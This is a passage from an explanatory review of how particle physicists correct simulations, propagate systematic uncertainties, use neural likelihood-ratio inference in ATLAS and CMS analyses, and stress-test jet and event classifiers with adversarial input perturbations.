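They then give each simulated signal event the weight r(x) and train the classifier on the weighted events and the real background. If events with very clean tracks are half as common among real control decays as among simulated ones, simulated signal events with such tracks get a weight of one half. Clean tracks then no longer distinguish signal from background, so the classifier does not learn to use them. This is better than testing the classifier on control decays after training, because a classifier could pass that test by treating control decays differently. Weighting uses the control sample to correct the training data, so the classifier does not have to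 be applied to control decays at all.

The correction still depends on r(x) being the same for signal as for the control decay, which nobody can check without real signal. It also cannot correct types of signal event that are very rare among control decays.

In *Search for τ⁻→μ⁻μ⁺μ⁻ decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data*, the LHCb Collaboration (2026) looked for the same decay as the contestants and used the D_s decay to correct its simulation. It weighted the simulated events with a software package that Rogozhnikov's paper introduced. Its two classifiers still scored real and simulated D_s decays slightly differently, so the collaboration derived further correction factors from those differences. It did not find the tau decay and concluded with 90 percent confidence that at most 1.9 in 100 million taus decay this way.

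Weighting simulated events may worsen their agreement with data for properties left out of the calculation, and large weights increase the random error, as Daumann, Donega and colleagues (2024) note in *One flow to correct them all*. They instead use a neural network to shift the properties of simulated events, much as ATLAS shifts its tagger's scores. They demonstrated the method on artificial data, using a simulation that got several properties and the correlations between them wrong.

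### Training a network to ignore the difference

A third approach, domain adaptation, leaves the simulation as it is and trains the classifier to use features that look alike in simulation and data. The usual method resembles the adversarial training that makes a score independent of mass, except that the adversary learns to distinguish real events from simulated ones.

Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*, applied adversarial training to the contest's data. It reduced the network's KS distance on the control decay from 0.19 to 0.06, but also reduced its accuracy on simulation from 88.1 to 84.0 percent. They concluded that any signal such a network found "would be directly validated as a discovery". This does not follow, because they both trained the adversary and measured the agreement on control decays. The network could still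 behave differently on signal, as Louppe and Head's tree did.

CMS uses the method in its tau tagger, DeepTau. A tau decays into hadrons (particles made of quarks) about 65 percent of the time, and the result looks like a narrow jet. CMS trained the previous version, v2.1, only on simulation. According to *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), its scores in simulation and data increasingly disagreed toward the top of the range, where agreement matters most because the tau samples are purest. Scale factors corrected only the pass rates. Removing the badly simulated inputs was not a good option, because the errors involved combinations of many inputs that were useful for recognizing taus.

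For version 2.5, CMS first trained the network to classify about 100 million simulated candidates as taus, jets, electrons or muons. It then added a subnetwork that received the same processed inputs as the final classification layers and had to guess whether a candidate was real or simulated. The two parts trained together. Each weight w in the layers they shared changed according to

G = k₁ ∂L_class/∂w − k₂ ∂L_adv/∂w,

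where L_class is the penalty for classification errors and L_adv the penalty for wrong guesses about real and simulated candidates. Training moves each weight in the direction opposite to G. As with the mass adversary, the minus sign favors changes that make the subnetwork guess worse. The subnetwork's own layers train normally. CMS chose k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10.

Suppose a small increase in one weight would reduce the classification penalty at a rate of 0.02 and the subnetwork's penalty at a rate of 0.005. Then G = −0.02 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.03. G is positive, so the weight decreases. This reduces the network's use of a feature that helps identify taus, because the same feature also reveals which candidates are simulated.

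The subnetwork needed taus from real collisions, which CMS took from Z bosons that decay into two taus. CMS selected events in which one tau had decayed into a muon and used the other as the candidate. According to the simulation, 76 percent of the candidates were genuine taus. The rest could cause a problem, because the method assumes that the real and simulated samples have the same composition. If only 70 percent of the real candidates were taus, a perfect tagger should give them lower scores on average than the simulated ones. Training would penalize this correct difference, and so discourage the use of features that separate taus from jets. CMS says the main challenge of the method is finding a sample with enough genuine taus and a well-understood background.

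In the highest range of scores, the difference between the numbers of candidates in data and simulation fell from 17.4 to 0.9 percent. More than 96 percent of the candidates there were genuine taus, so their composition mattered little. However, CMS measured the 0.9 percent in the same selection of 2018 data it had used to train the subnetwork, so the figure is probably too low for other events.

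The 2022 data were a harder test because the collision energy was higher, each beam crossing produced an average of 46 collisions instead of 37, and the detector's performance had changed. Agreement at the highest scores was again clearly better than without domain adaptation, but noticeable differences remained. CMS expects that retraining with 2022 data would bring the agreement close to the 2018 level.

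CMS tested an earlier network on a separate kind of event from the start. *A deep neural network to search for new long-lived particles* (CMS Collaboration, 2019) describes a tagger for jets that start some distance from the collision. Without domain adaptation, the number of jets in a given range of scores could differ by up to 50 percent between simulation and data. CMS trained the adversary used for domain adaptation on events with one muon, and noted that agreement in those events should therefore improve. It also compared events with two muons, which were not used to train the adversary, and agreement improved there too. Both samples contain ordinary jets, so this supports the tagger's estimated mistag rate but not its efficiency for hypothetical long-lived particles. CMS later used the technique in *Search for long-lived heavy neutral leptons* (2023).

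DeepTau v2.5 lets through 30 to 50 percent fewer jets than v2.1 at the same efficiency, but CMS attributes this to better training in general, including a larger and more balanced sample. At high momentum and strict thresholds, v2.5 is slightly worse than v2.1 at rejecting electrons and muons, probably because domain adaptation discouraged the use of some combinations of features that identify them but differ between simulation and data. CMS still measures scale factors for v2.5 on real Z decays, separately for 2018 and 2022.

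## Carrying systematic uncertainties into the result

Scale factors, control regions and corrections to the simulation all leave possible errors. Physicists call these systematic uncertainties, because collecting more events of the same kind need not reduce them. Physicists must work out how far these errors could move the number they publish. That number is often the signal strength μ, the amount of signal divided by the amount the theory predicts, so 0 means no signal and 1 means exactly the predicted amount.

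### Varying the simulation

Physicists start by listing the errors they suspect. For each one they make altered versions of the simulation, for example one with all jet energies raised by one standard deviation of their uncertainty and one with them lowered by the same amount. They run the classifier on the altered events and record how the histogram of scores changes.

Suppose the standard simulation puts 600, 250 and 100 background events in three bins of increasing score. With higher jet energies the numbers are 606, 260 and 110. The total rises by less than 3 percent, but the top bin, where most of the signal should be, rises by 10 percent. An uncertainty in the total number of events would leave out most of this effect.

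Physicists keep the classifier the same throughout, because it is the rule that will sort the real events and they want to know how many background events it would let through if the simulation were wrong. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) describes this as the usual procedure.

Physicists give each suspected error its own number, called a nuisance parameter because it affects the result but isn't what they set out to measure. If α stands for the error in the jet energies, α = 0 is the standard simulation, and α = +1 and α = −1 are the two altered simulations. Physicists draw a smooth curve through the three known counts in each bin. The ATLAS Collaboration uses a polynomial between −1 and +1 and an exponential outside that range, so α = 2 would give 100 × 1.1², or 121, background events in the top bin.

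When there are many nuisance parameters, physicists usually multiply the parameters' effects together, as though each error acted independently. They seldom have a choice, because most simulated samples vary only one parameter at a time. If two errors together have a larger effect than the product of their separate effects, the fit will not account for the difference.

### Fitting one bin

A fit then adjusts the signal strength and all the nuisance parameters together. The top bin is enough to show how this works. Suppose it should contain 100 background events, with an uncertainty of 10 percent, and 50 signal events if μ = 1. If physicists count n events, the likelihood of that count is

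L(μ, α) = Poisson(n | 50μ + 100 + 10α) × exp(−α²/2).

The first factor is the probability of counting n events when the expected number is 50μ + 100 + 10α. Treating the dependence on α as linear is accurate enough here. The second factor represents the calibration that gave the 10 percent uncertainty. It lets the fit move α away from 0 but penalizes large moves.

To test a particular value of μ, physicists calculate the profile likelihood ratio

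t_μ = −2 ln [L(μ, α_μ) / L(μ̂, α̂)].

Here μ̂ and α̂ are the values that together fit the data best, and α_μ is the value of α that fits best when μ is held fixed. Each value of μ is therefore tested with the background that fits best under that value, taking the calibration into account. In large samples, t_μ is below 1 in 68.27 percent of experiments if μ is the true value, so the values of μ for which t_μ is at most 1 form a 68 percent confidence interval. For a 95 percent interval, the limit on t_μ is about 4.

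Suppose physicists count 120 events, 20 more than the expected background. If they knew the background exactly, t₀ would be 3.76, and its square root gives the significance of the excess, 1.9 sigma. With the 10 percent uncertainty, the fit without signal sets α to 0.95, which raises the background to 109.5 and accounts for part of the excess. This lowers t₀ to 1.88 and the significance to 1.4 sigma.

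The error on μ can be estimated by hand when there is little or no signal. A count of 100 fluctuates by about 10 events, and 50 events correspond to one unit of μ, so the statistical error is 10/50, or 0.20. The background uncertainty is also 10 events. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 14.1 events, or an error on μ of 0.28.

A control region can reduce this. Suppose physicists have one with 300 expected background events and no signal, and the same α governs the background there. A count of 300 has a random error of 5.8 percent. Combined with the 10 percent that physicists already had, it determines the background to

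1 / √(1/10² + 1/5.8²) = 5 percent.

The error on μ is then √(10² + 5²)/50, or 0.22, only slightly worse than if the background were known exactly.

The control region matters more as data accumulate. With a hundred times as much data, the statistical error would fall to 0.02, but a fixed background uncertainty of 10 percent would still contribute 0.20. If the control region grew with the data, it would measure the background to about 0.6 percent, and the total error would be 0.023.

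### Pulls and impacts

A real fit may have more than a hundred nuisance parameters. To see what the fit has done with them, physicists look at two numbers for each.

The pull measures how far the data have moved a nuisance parameter from its starting value, divided by its uncertainty after the fit. If the control region contained 330 events instead of 300, the fit would give α = 0.74, between the calibration's value of 0 and the control region's value of 1. The uncertainty in α would be 0.51, so the pull would be about 1.45. A pull of this size is unremarkable among a hundred parameters. A much larger one suggests that the calibration was wrong, or that the change in this parameter is compensating for some other fault in the simulation.

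A nuisance parameter's impact is how much its uncertainty moves the result. To measure it, physicists traditionally fix the parameter one standard deviation above or below its best-fit value, refit everything else and note the change in μ. Without the control region, one standard deviation of α is 10 background events, so the impact is 0.20. Adding the control region halves the impact to 0.10.

Under a newer definition, physicists instead shift the calibration result by its stated uncertainty and repeat the whole fit with every parameter free. In the example, shifting the calibration result by 10 percent moves the fitted background by only 2.5 percent, because the control region has three quarters of the weight. The impact is therefore 0.05. The rest of the 0.10 comes from random fluctuations in the control region, so it counts as a statistical error, which more data would reduce. Unlike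 the older definition, this one lets physicists divide the total error consistently into statistical and systematic parts.

Physicists welcome a control region that narrows the uncertainty in a background, but the ATLAS Collaboration warns against fits that determine a nuisance parameter much more precisely than the outside measurement did. Suppose calibrations give the jet energies to 1 percent and a fit to a million events gives them to 0.1 percent. The fit's precision depends on the assumption that a single number describes the error for all jets, at low and high energy. If the error varies from jet to jet, the extra precision is not real. Physicists can test for this by splitting the parameter into several independent ones and checking whether the result changes.

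### When there are only two simulations

Calibrations can measure the true scale of jet energies, but some errors in the theory have no such scale. For example, simulation programs use rival models of how quarks turn into jets. Pythia models the force between quarks as a string that stretches and breaks, while Herwig gathers quarks and gluons into clusters that then decay. Physicists commonly run both, treat the difference between their predictions as one standard deviation, and give it a nuisance parameter like any other.

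This is called a two-point uncertainty, and its statistical meaning is doubtful. The truth may not lie between the two programs' predictions, and the difference between the predictions may not be typical of how far either is from the truth, since the programs could share a mistake. Physicists rely on the hope that this difference is at least about as large as either prediction's error.

Physicists could try to remove such an uncertainty by training the classifier to ignore it. The adversarial method that makes a score independent of mass can also make it independent of the choice of simulation. The two programs would then predict nearly the same number of events, so the usual estimate of the uncertainty would be close to zero.

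Ghosh and Nachman tested what happens to the actual error. They trained a small network on simulated events from Pythia to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets, using seven jet properties. At a threshold that kept 10 percent of the W boson jets, the network's rejection of ordinary jets differed by about 40 percent between Pythia and Herwig. They then trained a second network on events from both programs, with an adversary that tried to infer from the network's score which program had produced a jet. The second network classified jets less well, but the difference between the programs fell to about 20 percent.

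A third program, Sherpa, stood in for real data, and neither network had seen its events during training. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same for both networks. Adversarial training had halved the estimated uncertainty without bringing the prediction closer to Sherpa's.

In the one-bin example, suppose two programs predict 100 and 110 background events and the true number is 112. The physicists quote an uncertainty of 10 percent and an error on μ of 0.28. After adversarial training, the programs predict 100 and 105. The quoted error falls to 0.22, the same improvement that the control region brought, but without any new measurement. The true number is still 112, so the prediction is still 12 events too low, which shifts μ by 0.24, now more than the quoted error.

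Ghosh and Nachman found the same effect with an uncertainty that varies continuously. Calculations of collision rates are approximate and depend on an arbitrary quantity called the factorization scale, which would drop out of an exact calculation. Physicists halve and double it to see how much the answer changes. Ghosh and Nachman trained networks to separate events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and ordinary jets. They used a crude calculation as the simulation and a more accurate one as the truth. Adversarial training cut the network's sensitivity to the factorization scale by at least half and its rejection by about half, but the difference between the crude and the accurate calculation stayed the same or grew.

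Ghosh and Nachman argue that adding Sherpa to the training would still leave out some variation, as long as nobody has a complete list of the ways the theory could be wrong. They accept decorrelation when physicists can break an uncertainty down into components with a clear statistical meaning, because a classifier whose output doesn't depend on those components does reduce the error. For other theory uncertainties, they advise leaving the dependence in place, since the disagreement between simulations is often the only evidence of how large the error might be.

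### The FAIR Universe contest

Groups that develop methods for handling systematic uncertainties have usually tested them on their own data, which makes the methods hard to compare. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, gave all entrants the same problem. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, which was to measure Higgs bosons decaying into tau leptons, the same measurement on which He and colleagues compared control regions.

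The organizers supplied 280 million simulated events, each with 28 properties, and a program that could distort them in six ways, one for each nuisance parameter. Three distortions changed measured quantities. Tau and jet energies were each uncertain by 1 percent, and the missing momentum could contain extra noise. The other three changed the amount of background, by 0.1 percent for the total, 2 percent for pairs of top quarks and 25 percent for pairs of W or Z bosons.

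These uncertainties are small, but the signal was also small compared with the background. Each test sample represented about two weeks of collisions and contained, on average, 1,015 Higgs events and 1.05 million background events. An error of 0.1 percent in the total background is about 1,050 events, more than the whole signal. Selecting the most promising events did not solve the problem. In one team's main signal region, the standard theory predicts 226 Higgs events, while raising all jet energies by 1 percent adds about 900 events to the largest background.

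For each sample, an entrant's program had to report an interval that should contain the true signal strength 68.27 percent of the time. The organizers knew the true value and could therefore measure the coverage, the share of intervals that contained it. If w is the average width of the intervals and c is their coverage, the score was

score = −ln [(w + 0.01) × f(c)].

Narrow intervals scored higher, but only if their coverage was right. The penalty f was 1 if the coverage was within two standard deviations of 68.27 percent, where the standard deviation is the random error to be expected in a test with N samples:

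σ = √(0.6827 × 0.3173 / N).

Beyond that, f grew as the fourth power of the excess if the coverage was too low and as the third power if it was too high. The organizers penalized low coverage more heavily because particle physicists consider overconfidence the worse fault.

Two entries tied for first place. One came from a team at the Institute for High Energy Physics in Vienna, which describes its method in *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties* (Benato, Giordano and colleagues, 2025). One set of networks estimates the probability that an event comes from the Higgs boson or from each of the three backgrounds. Another set learns how the probability of seeing such an event changes when the tau energies, jet energies or missing momentum are mismeasured, including the joint effect of two errors. Changes in the amount of background follow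 simple formulas and need no network. The team combined all of this in a profile likelihood and included regions with hardly any signal to constrain the nuisance parameters. One of these regions held 95 percent of all events and mainly constrained the total background. According to the contest paper, the method's intervals were 20 percent better than those from a conventional histogram of classifier scores.

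The other winner, Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois, kept the histogram but tried to make the scores more stable. Elsharkawy trained networks to assign high probability to one class of events and low probability to the other, then gave their outputs as extra inputs to a classifier trained on samples with many different distortions. A fit to the histogram of the classifier's scores estimated the signal strength and the two energy scales. Elsharkawy then simulated how widely such estimates scatter for each possible true value, and used this to turn the estimate into an interval. Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University, who placed third, used decision trees that predicted the interval directly from summary statistics of each sample. The trees took an hour to train on one processor core.

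All three did worse in the final evaluation than on the public leaderboard, according to Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, and the contest paper:

| Entry | Public score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.878 | −0.582 |
| Elsharkawy | 0.823 | −0.576 |
| Hashizume | 0.179 | −2.16 |

The organizers do not explain the drop, but it probably resulted from their scoring rule. The public scores came from 1,000 samples, so the coverage could be wrong by 2.9 percentage points before any penalty applied. The final scores came from 100,000 samples, which reduced the allowance to 0.29 points. If the widths stayed the same, a coverage error of half a percentage point would account for the entire drop of both winners, and an error of 0.6 points would account for Hashizume's. Luck may also have contributed, because the public test used only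 ten true signal strengths and entrants could submit repeatedly and keep their best score.

An error of half a point in coverage is small by the field's standards. The two versions of He and colleagues' analysis fell short by 1.3 and 3.1 points. The two winners' results were only loosely correlated, so the organizers conclude that a better method than either must exist.

Entrants could use one trick that would not work in a real measurement. They knew the true signal strength was never above 3, so they could safely narrow their intervals by cutting them off there.

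A more important limit is that the entrants knew exactly which errors to expect. They had the program that produced the distortions and could generate as many distorted samples as they liked. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues call this the regime of "known unknowns" and state that the contest did not address unexpected biases. Its coverage figures therefore show only that a fit can handle errors its designers anticipated.

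### Putting the network's output into the likelihood

The Vienna team's main fit uses the networks' outputs as probabilities rather than counting events in bins. This approach is called neural simulation-based inference. ATLAS has developed its own version and applied it to real collisions.

From the ideal score s, physicists can recover how much more probable an event is in signal than in background:

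p(x|S) / p(x|B) = s / (1 − s).

The same method works for any two hypotheses, such as two values of the signal strength. Physicists multiply the ratios for all the events to see which hypothesis fits the data better. Because each event has its own ratio, this avoids the information loss that comes from treating all the events in a bin as alike.

But the ratios have to be right, because physicists give up the protection against poor training that comes from counting events in bins. Suppose the data contain 1,000 events and the network overestimates the ratio between two hypotheses by 1 percent for each event. The errors multiply across events and shift the logarithmic quantity used in the fit by 2 × 1,000 × ln 1.01, or about 20. A 68 percent interval ends where that quantity has risen by 1 from its minimum, so an error too small to notice in a single score could push the result far outside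 its stated interval.

ATLAS accepted this risk for a measurement in which histograms work especially badly. Two gluons can produce a pair of Z bosons either through a Higgs boson or without one, and in quantum mechanics the two possibilities interfere. When the pair's mass is far above the Higgs boson's usual 125 GeV, physicists call the Higgs boson off-shell, and the interference is large and negative. The expected number of events is

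N(μ) = μS + √μ I + B,

where S is the signal, B the background and I the interference. With the round figures S = 10, I = −20 and B = 100, physicists would expect 100 events without a Higgs boson, 90 at the predicted strength and 100 again at four times that strength. A simple count of 100 could not distinguish the first case from the last. The properties of the events could, but the most informative combination of properties differs from one value of μ to the next, and a histogram of a single score can be ideal for only one of them.

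ATLAS therefore trained networks to compare each process with a fixed reference sample, and combined their ratios using a formula like the one above. The reference consists of signal events, because a ratio becomes unstable where the reference has almost no events. To account for systematic uncertainties, ATLAS trained more networks to distinguish the standard simulation from each altered one. The nuisance parameters then change the probability of each event instead of the count in each bin.

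### How ATLAS checks the ratios

If a network has learned the ratio between two samples correctly, physicists can use it to reweight one sample to match the other. The ATLAS Collaboration calls this check reweighting closure. It multiplies the weight of each event in one sample by the estimated ratio and compares the result with the other sample. The distributions should agree for every property, including those the network never received. The total weights should agree too, and this simple test would expose the uniform 1 percent error above. ATLAS also trains a second classifier to look for any remaining difference, as Rogozhnikov did with simulation and data.

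A calibration curve tests whether a classifier's scores can be read as probabilities. Physicists mix equal amounts of two simulated samples and group the events by score. Among events that score about 0.7, 70 percent should come from the first sample. Because this only tests averages, the scores could still be too high for some events in a group and too low for others.

Individual networks also differ by chance, because they start from random settings and learn from a finite number of events. In its demonstration of the method, ATLAS trained ensembles of 500 networks and averaged their outputs. Each network was trained on a random resampling of the training data, and training took about 4,000 GPU-hours. Where the networks' outputs for an event diverge, the training data were too sparse. ATLAS measures how much this scatter moves the fitted signal strength and adds a nuisance parameter for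 it. A mistake common to all 500 networks would not show up in the scatter, so the ensemble cannot replace the other checks.

Finally, ATLAS repeats the experiment in simulation. For a given true signal strength, it draws 15,000 artificial datasets at random, calculates t_μ for each, and finds the value that 68.27 percent of the results fall below. That value replaces the standard limit of 1. The intervals then have the right coverage even if the networks' ratios are somewhat wrong, as long as the artificial datasets resemble real ones. An inaccurate network makes the intervals wider, much as a poor classifier makes a counting analysis less sensitive.

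This argument has a weak point. ATLAS produces datasets for many signal strengths by reweighting one large simulated sample, and the weights also come from neural networks. An error in those networks could distort the artificial datasets and the fit in the same way, so the closure checks against samples with an independently known composition are essential. Because all of these checks take place in simulation, ATLAS also recommends testing the ratios on real data from control regions.

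### The off-shell Higgs measurement

*Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) applied the method to events in which the two Z bosons decay into four electrons or muons. A first network divided the events into a signal region and a control region. In the control region, ATLAS only counted events by number of jets, to measure the largest background. In the signal region, it used 14 properties of each event and between 100 and 700 networks for each process.

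The fit had 127 nuisance parameters, and none moved significantly from its starting value. ATLAS also tested the fit on an artificial dataset in which a different program simulated the largest background, and the fit still recovered the correct signal strength.

The measured signal strength was 0.87, with an uncertainty of +0.75 and −0.54. ATLAS rejected the hypothesis of no off-shell Higgs bosons at 2.5 sigma. An earlier analysis used the same collisions and event selection but with a histogram, and reached only 0.8 sigma.

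Part of that improvement was luck. ATLAS puts the chance of a result at least as strong as the one it got at 11 percent. It is fairer to compare the expected results, which were 1.3 sigma on average for the new method and 0.5 for the old histogram analysis. If significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, as it roughly does in simpler searches, the histogram analysis would have needed almost seven times as many collisions to reach an expected 1.3 sigma.

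Adding events in which one Z boson decays into neutrinos gave a significance of 3.7 sigma, against an expected 2.4. ATLAS also estimated the Higgs boson's width, the tiny natural spread of its mass, by comparing the off-shell rate with the rate at the usual mass. The detector's resolution is hundreds of times too coarse to measure the width directly. The estimate was 4.3 MeV (thousandths of a GeV), with an uncertainty of +2.7 and −1.9, which agrees with the predicted 4.1. It assumes that no unknown particle changes one of the two rates without changing the other.

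In the four-lepton measurement, random fluctuations in the data contributed +0.73 and −0.50 to the uncertainty in the signal strength. The systematic uncertainties together contributed +0.17 and −0.14, mostly from the theory of how gluons produce Z bosons and from the jet energies. The uncertainty from the limited number of simulated events, which includes the scatter among the networks, contributed less than 0.01.

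## Errors that pass every standard check

The 127 nuisance parameters in the off-shell Higgs measurement each represent a source of error that physicists anticipated. To find errors they did not anticipate, physicists compare simulation with real data, mostly using histograms of single quantities and correlations between pairs. But a simulation can pass all these comparisons and still misrepresent a more complicated pattern that a deep network uses.

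To find out how much harm this could do, some physicists use adversarial attacks, a technique borrowed from AI safety. They write a program that slightly alters a network's inputs in whatever way most harms its performance, and run it on simulated events. Then they check whether the usual plots would reveal the alterations. The attack changed 89 percent of a network's predictions in some of these studies and only 2 or 3 percent in others, mainly because the physicists allowed different alterations.

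### How small shifts add up

Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of 100 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is the average score of simulated signal events, so half of them pass. If every measurement is 0.05 lower in real signal events, each histogram shifts by the size of the random error in the average of 400 events, and the correlations don't change. But the score falls by 100 × 0.05, or 5, so only 31 percent of real signal events pass.

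If the 100 shifts had random directions, they would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by 0.5 and the efficiency by 2 percentage points. The harm comes from shifts that all push the score the same way, which an attack is designed to find.

Physicists could detect this error by comparing real and simulated scores if they had a sample of real signal, as they do for b-jets. Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, used simulated jets to attack a b-jet tagger that takes 184 inputs. Their alterations to the inputs stayed within the usual differences between data and simulation, but the tagger's efficiency fell from 73 to 60 percent at a mistag rate of 1 percent. In a real experiment, physicists would measure the lower efficiency and apply a scale factor of 0.82, without needing to know the cause. They could not measure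 or correct the loss this way for a particle that nobody has observed.

### An attack that leaves the control plots in agreement

Nachman and Shimmin imagined a demon that alters jets before they are observed, to confuse a network as much as possible while being hard to notice. They trained two networks on simulated jets to distinguish those produced by Z bosons from ordinary ones. One network received the momentum and direction of up to 64 energy deposits in each jet, about 200 numbers. The other received only four physical quantities: the jet's transverse momentum, direction and mass, and a measure of whether it has two prongs. At their best thresholds, the first network multiplied the significance of a signal by about 2.5 and the second by about 1.5.

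Their first attack changed each signal jet separately, using the rule

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x),

where x is one of the measurements and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The sign of the derivative shows which direction makes the answer worse. Ten steps with ε = 0.001 changed each deposit's momentum by about 1 percent at most, and its direction by a similarly small amount. Both networks lost about 30 percent of their significance. At the threshold chosen in advance, the simpler network would have made the search worse than using no classifier.

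This attack was unrealistic because it altered only signal jets and did nothing to keep measurable quantities such as the mass unchanged. For a second attack, Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to alter signal and background jets by the same rule. They rewarded it for making signal look like background and penalized it for changing the mass, transverse momentum or score of a background jet.

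They then treated the altered background jets as if they were real data and compared them with the original simulation in a control region. The χ² values were 14.7 for the score, 25.0 for the momentum and 37.8 for the mass. Perfect agreement would typically give about 14, 40 and 40, so physicists would have had no reason to doubt the simulation. But in the signal region, the significance was lower than expected, by about 25 percent for the detailed network and 15 percent for the simpler one.

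The background had barely changed, so nearly all of the loss came from signal that no longer passed. If a search with the detailed network found nothing, the true upper limit on the particle's production rate would be about a third higher than the one the physicists published, so they might rule out a particle that exists. The attack could not produce a false discovery, because it had to leave the background almost unchanged.

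### Why the results range from 89 to 2 percent

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, measure the success of an attack by the fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted class changes:

F = (number of events with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / N,

where f(x) is the predicted class of the original event, f(x′) that of the altered one, and N the number of events. Their attack, CONSERVAttack, uses the network's derivatives to decide whether to raise or lower each input, tries changes of different sizes, and chooses the one that disturbs the histograms and correlations least.

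The first test used simulated Higgs boson events with 30 properties each and ten networks whose training differed only in the random starting settings. The average fooling ratio was 0.89. On a second task, recognizing jets from pairs of top quarks or W bosons, it was 0.675.

Such high ratios are possible because CONSERVAttack preserves the distributions of the whole dataset but does not keep changes to individual events within measurement error. If one event's jet momentum rises from 60 to 90 GeV and another's falls from 90 to 60, the histogram stays the same, but a detector that measures momentum to a few percent would not make errors that large. Such exchanges can move events far across the boundary between signal and background.

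The distributions also changed slightly, and Bechtle and colleagues judged the agreement by eye. In the jet task, the correlation matrix changed by 18 percent of its overall size. With 87 inputs, that means a typical correlation coefficient changed by at least 0.02, about twice the random error in a sample of 10,000 events. Physicists often accept larger disagreements, but a strict statistical test might have detected this one.

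Bechtle and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish altered events from original ones, and it easily detected most of the altered events that the first network had misclassified. So although these alterations pass the checks on histograms and correlations, they would probably fail Rogozhnikov's test, which uses a classifier to detect any difference between two samples.

An intermediate approach limits the changes to each event. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, describe an attack that minimizes

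(1/N) Σ [(x_i − x_i′)/σ_i]² + (score for the original class)²,

where N is now the number of inputs and σ_i is the measurement error of input i. A change of several σ costs more than it gains, so the attack leaves many events as they were. Physicists can also multiply all the errors by a factor s and see when the prediction changes. If it changes only when s is far above 1, the prediction is robust. This works for a single real event without a label, which is useful for experiments that find only a handful of candidates. But MiniFool may push the same quantity in the same direction in every event, and that would show up in a histogram.

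*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs et al., 2026) combined both kinds of limit. No input could move by more than three times its measurement error (for example, 2 percent of a momentum in two of the three tasks). The histograms and correlations had to stay the same, and the shifts had to scatter around zero with no preferred direction. Under these conditions, the fooling ratio was only 2 to 3 percent.

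Most of the events that changed class had scores close to the threshold. Small shifts can push these events across, but not events that are far from it. The attack also reduced the efficiency of each network, shown here at the same background rejection as a few simple cuts (fixed limits on physical quantities):

| Task | Network, original events | Network, altered events | Loss for network (points) | Loss for simple cuts (points) |
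|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 60.0% | 58.0% | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| Quark jets or gluon jets | 79.4% | 78.1% | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |
| Missing momentum above or below 60 GeV | 49.0% | 48.0% | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

Flek and colleagues also trained a second classifier to distinguish original top-quark events from altered ones. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. Their claim that the samples are statistically indistinguishable cannot be strictly true. If 60 percent of the original signal events and 58 percent of the altered ones pass the same threshold, the first network's score separates the samples slightly, with an AUC of at least 0.51. The second classifier missed this small difference, but physicists could find it by comparing scores in a large enough sample of real signal.

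### What a worst case can tell physicists

The obvious objection to these studies is that an attack uses the network's internal settings to find the most harmful change, whereas a mistake in a simulation arises independently of the network. Stein (2022), in the CMS talk *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, says it would be arbitrary and unlikely for real errors to follow the most harmful direction. Nachman and Shimmin agree that nothing in nature selects errors to fool the network. In the example with 100 measurements, random shifts moved the score a tenth as far as coordinated ones, so the result of an attack is a poor estimate of the error physicists should expect.

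A wrong assumption in a simulation about how quarks turn into particles changes many measurements in every jet together, so the resulting errors are not independent random shifts. An attack also doesn't need to know the exact network. When Bechtle and colleagues gave events altered to fool one network to others of the same design, about 70 percent of the predictions still changed. The weak points therefore depend largely on the task, the training data and the design, and less on one network's particular settings. This makes it more plausible that a simulation error could hit a weak point by accident, although it doesn't show that this is likely.

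Nachman and Shimmin propose using attacks to set an upper bound on how much an error can change a result. If even the most harmful error of some kind barely changes the result, physicists can ignore all errors of that kind, including those nobody has listed. If the attack changes the result a lot, they learn only that such an error could matter.

Even a small bound has two weaknesses. First, an attack may miss the worst alteration, so it gives physicists what Nachman and Shimmin call a "lower bound for the upper bound". Repeated failures by different attacks would make the bound more credible. Second, the bound covers only the alterations that the attack could make. Nachman and Shimmin's attacks could not add particles to a jet or split a particle in two, although they consider such processes especially hard to simulate. Flek and colleagues based their limits on the precision of detectors,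 so their small losses are weak evidence about errors in the theory of jets.

Within those limits, the losses are small. A fall from 60 to 58 percent is an error of about 3 percent in the efficiency, which would matter in a precise measurement but is negligible beside the uncertainty of more than 50 percent in the off-shell Higgs signal strength. Flek and colleagues describe their result as an "envelope" of possible errors, not as evidence of a bias in nature. But their thresholds were loose and let through between 12 and 51 percent of the background. The effect could be larger in searches that keep one background event in 10,000.

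When the bound is large, Bechtle and colleagues suggest that physicists first train a detector for altered events and remove the events it flags. If the remaining fooling ratio is no larger than the listed uncertainties, and the detector flags the same share of real and simulated events, they need no further uncertainty. Otherwise, they should look for an overlooked source of error and, if they find none, consider adding a further uncertainty.

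Researchers tried the comparison with real events on CMS collisions from 2012. Even at strict settings, the detector accepted about 80 percent of both real and simulated events. This suggests that the simulation had few errors of the kind the detector had learned to find, though it could still contain others.

The comparison with listed uncertainties is harder to justify, because a fooling ratio is not an error in a measured quantity. If as many events move into the selection as out of it, the count doesn't change. But in a search that expects 100 out of a million background events to pass, a fooling ratio of 0.1 percent could add 1,000 events. It would be safer to use the change in efficiency, as Flek and colleagues recommend, or the change in the background count.

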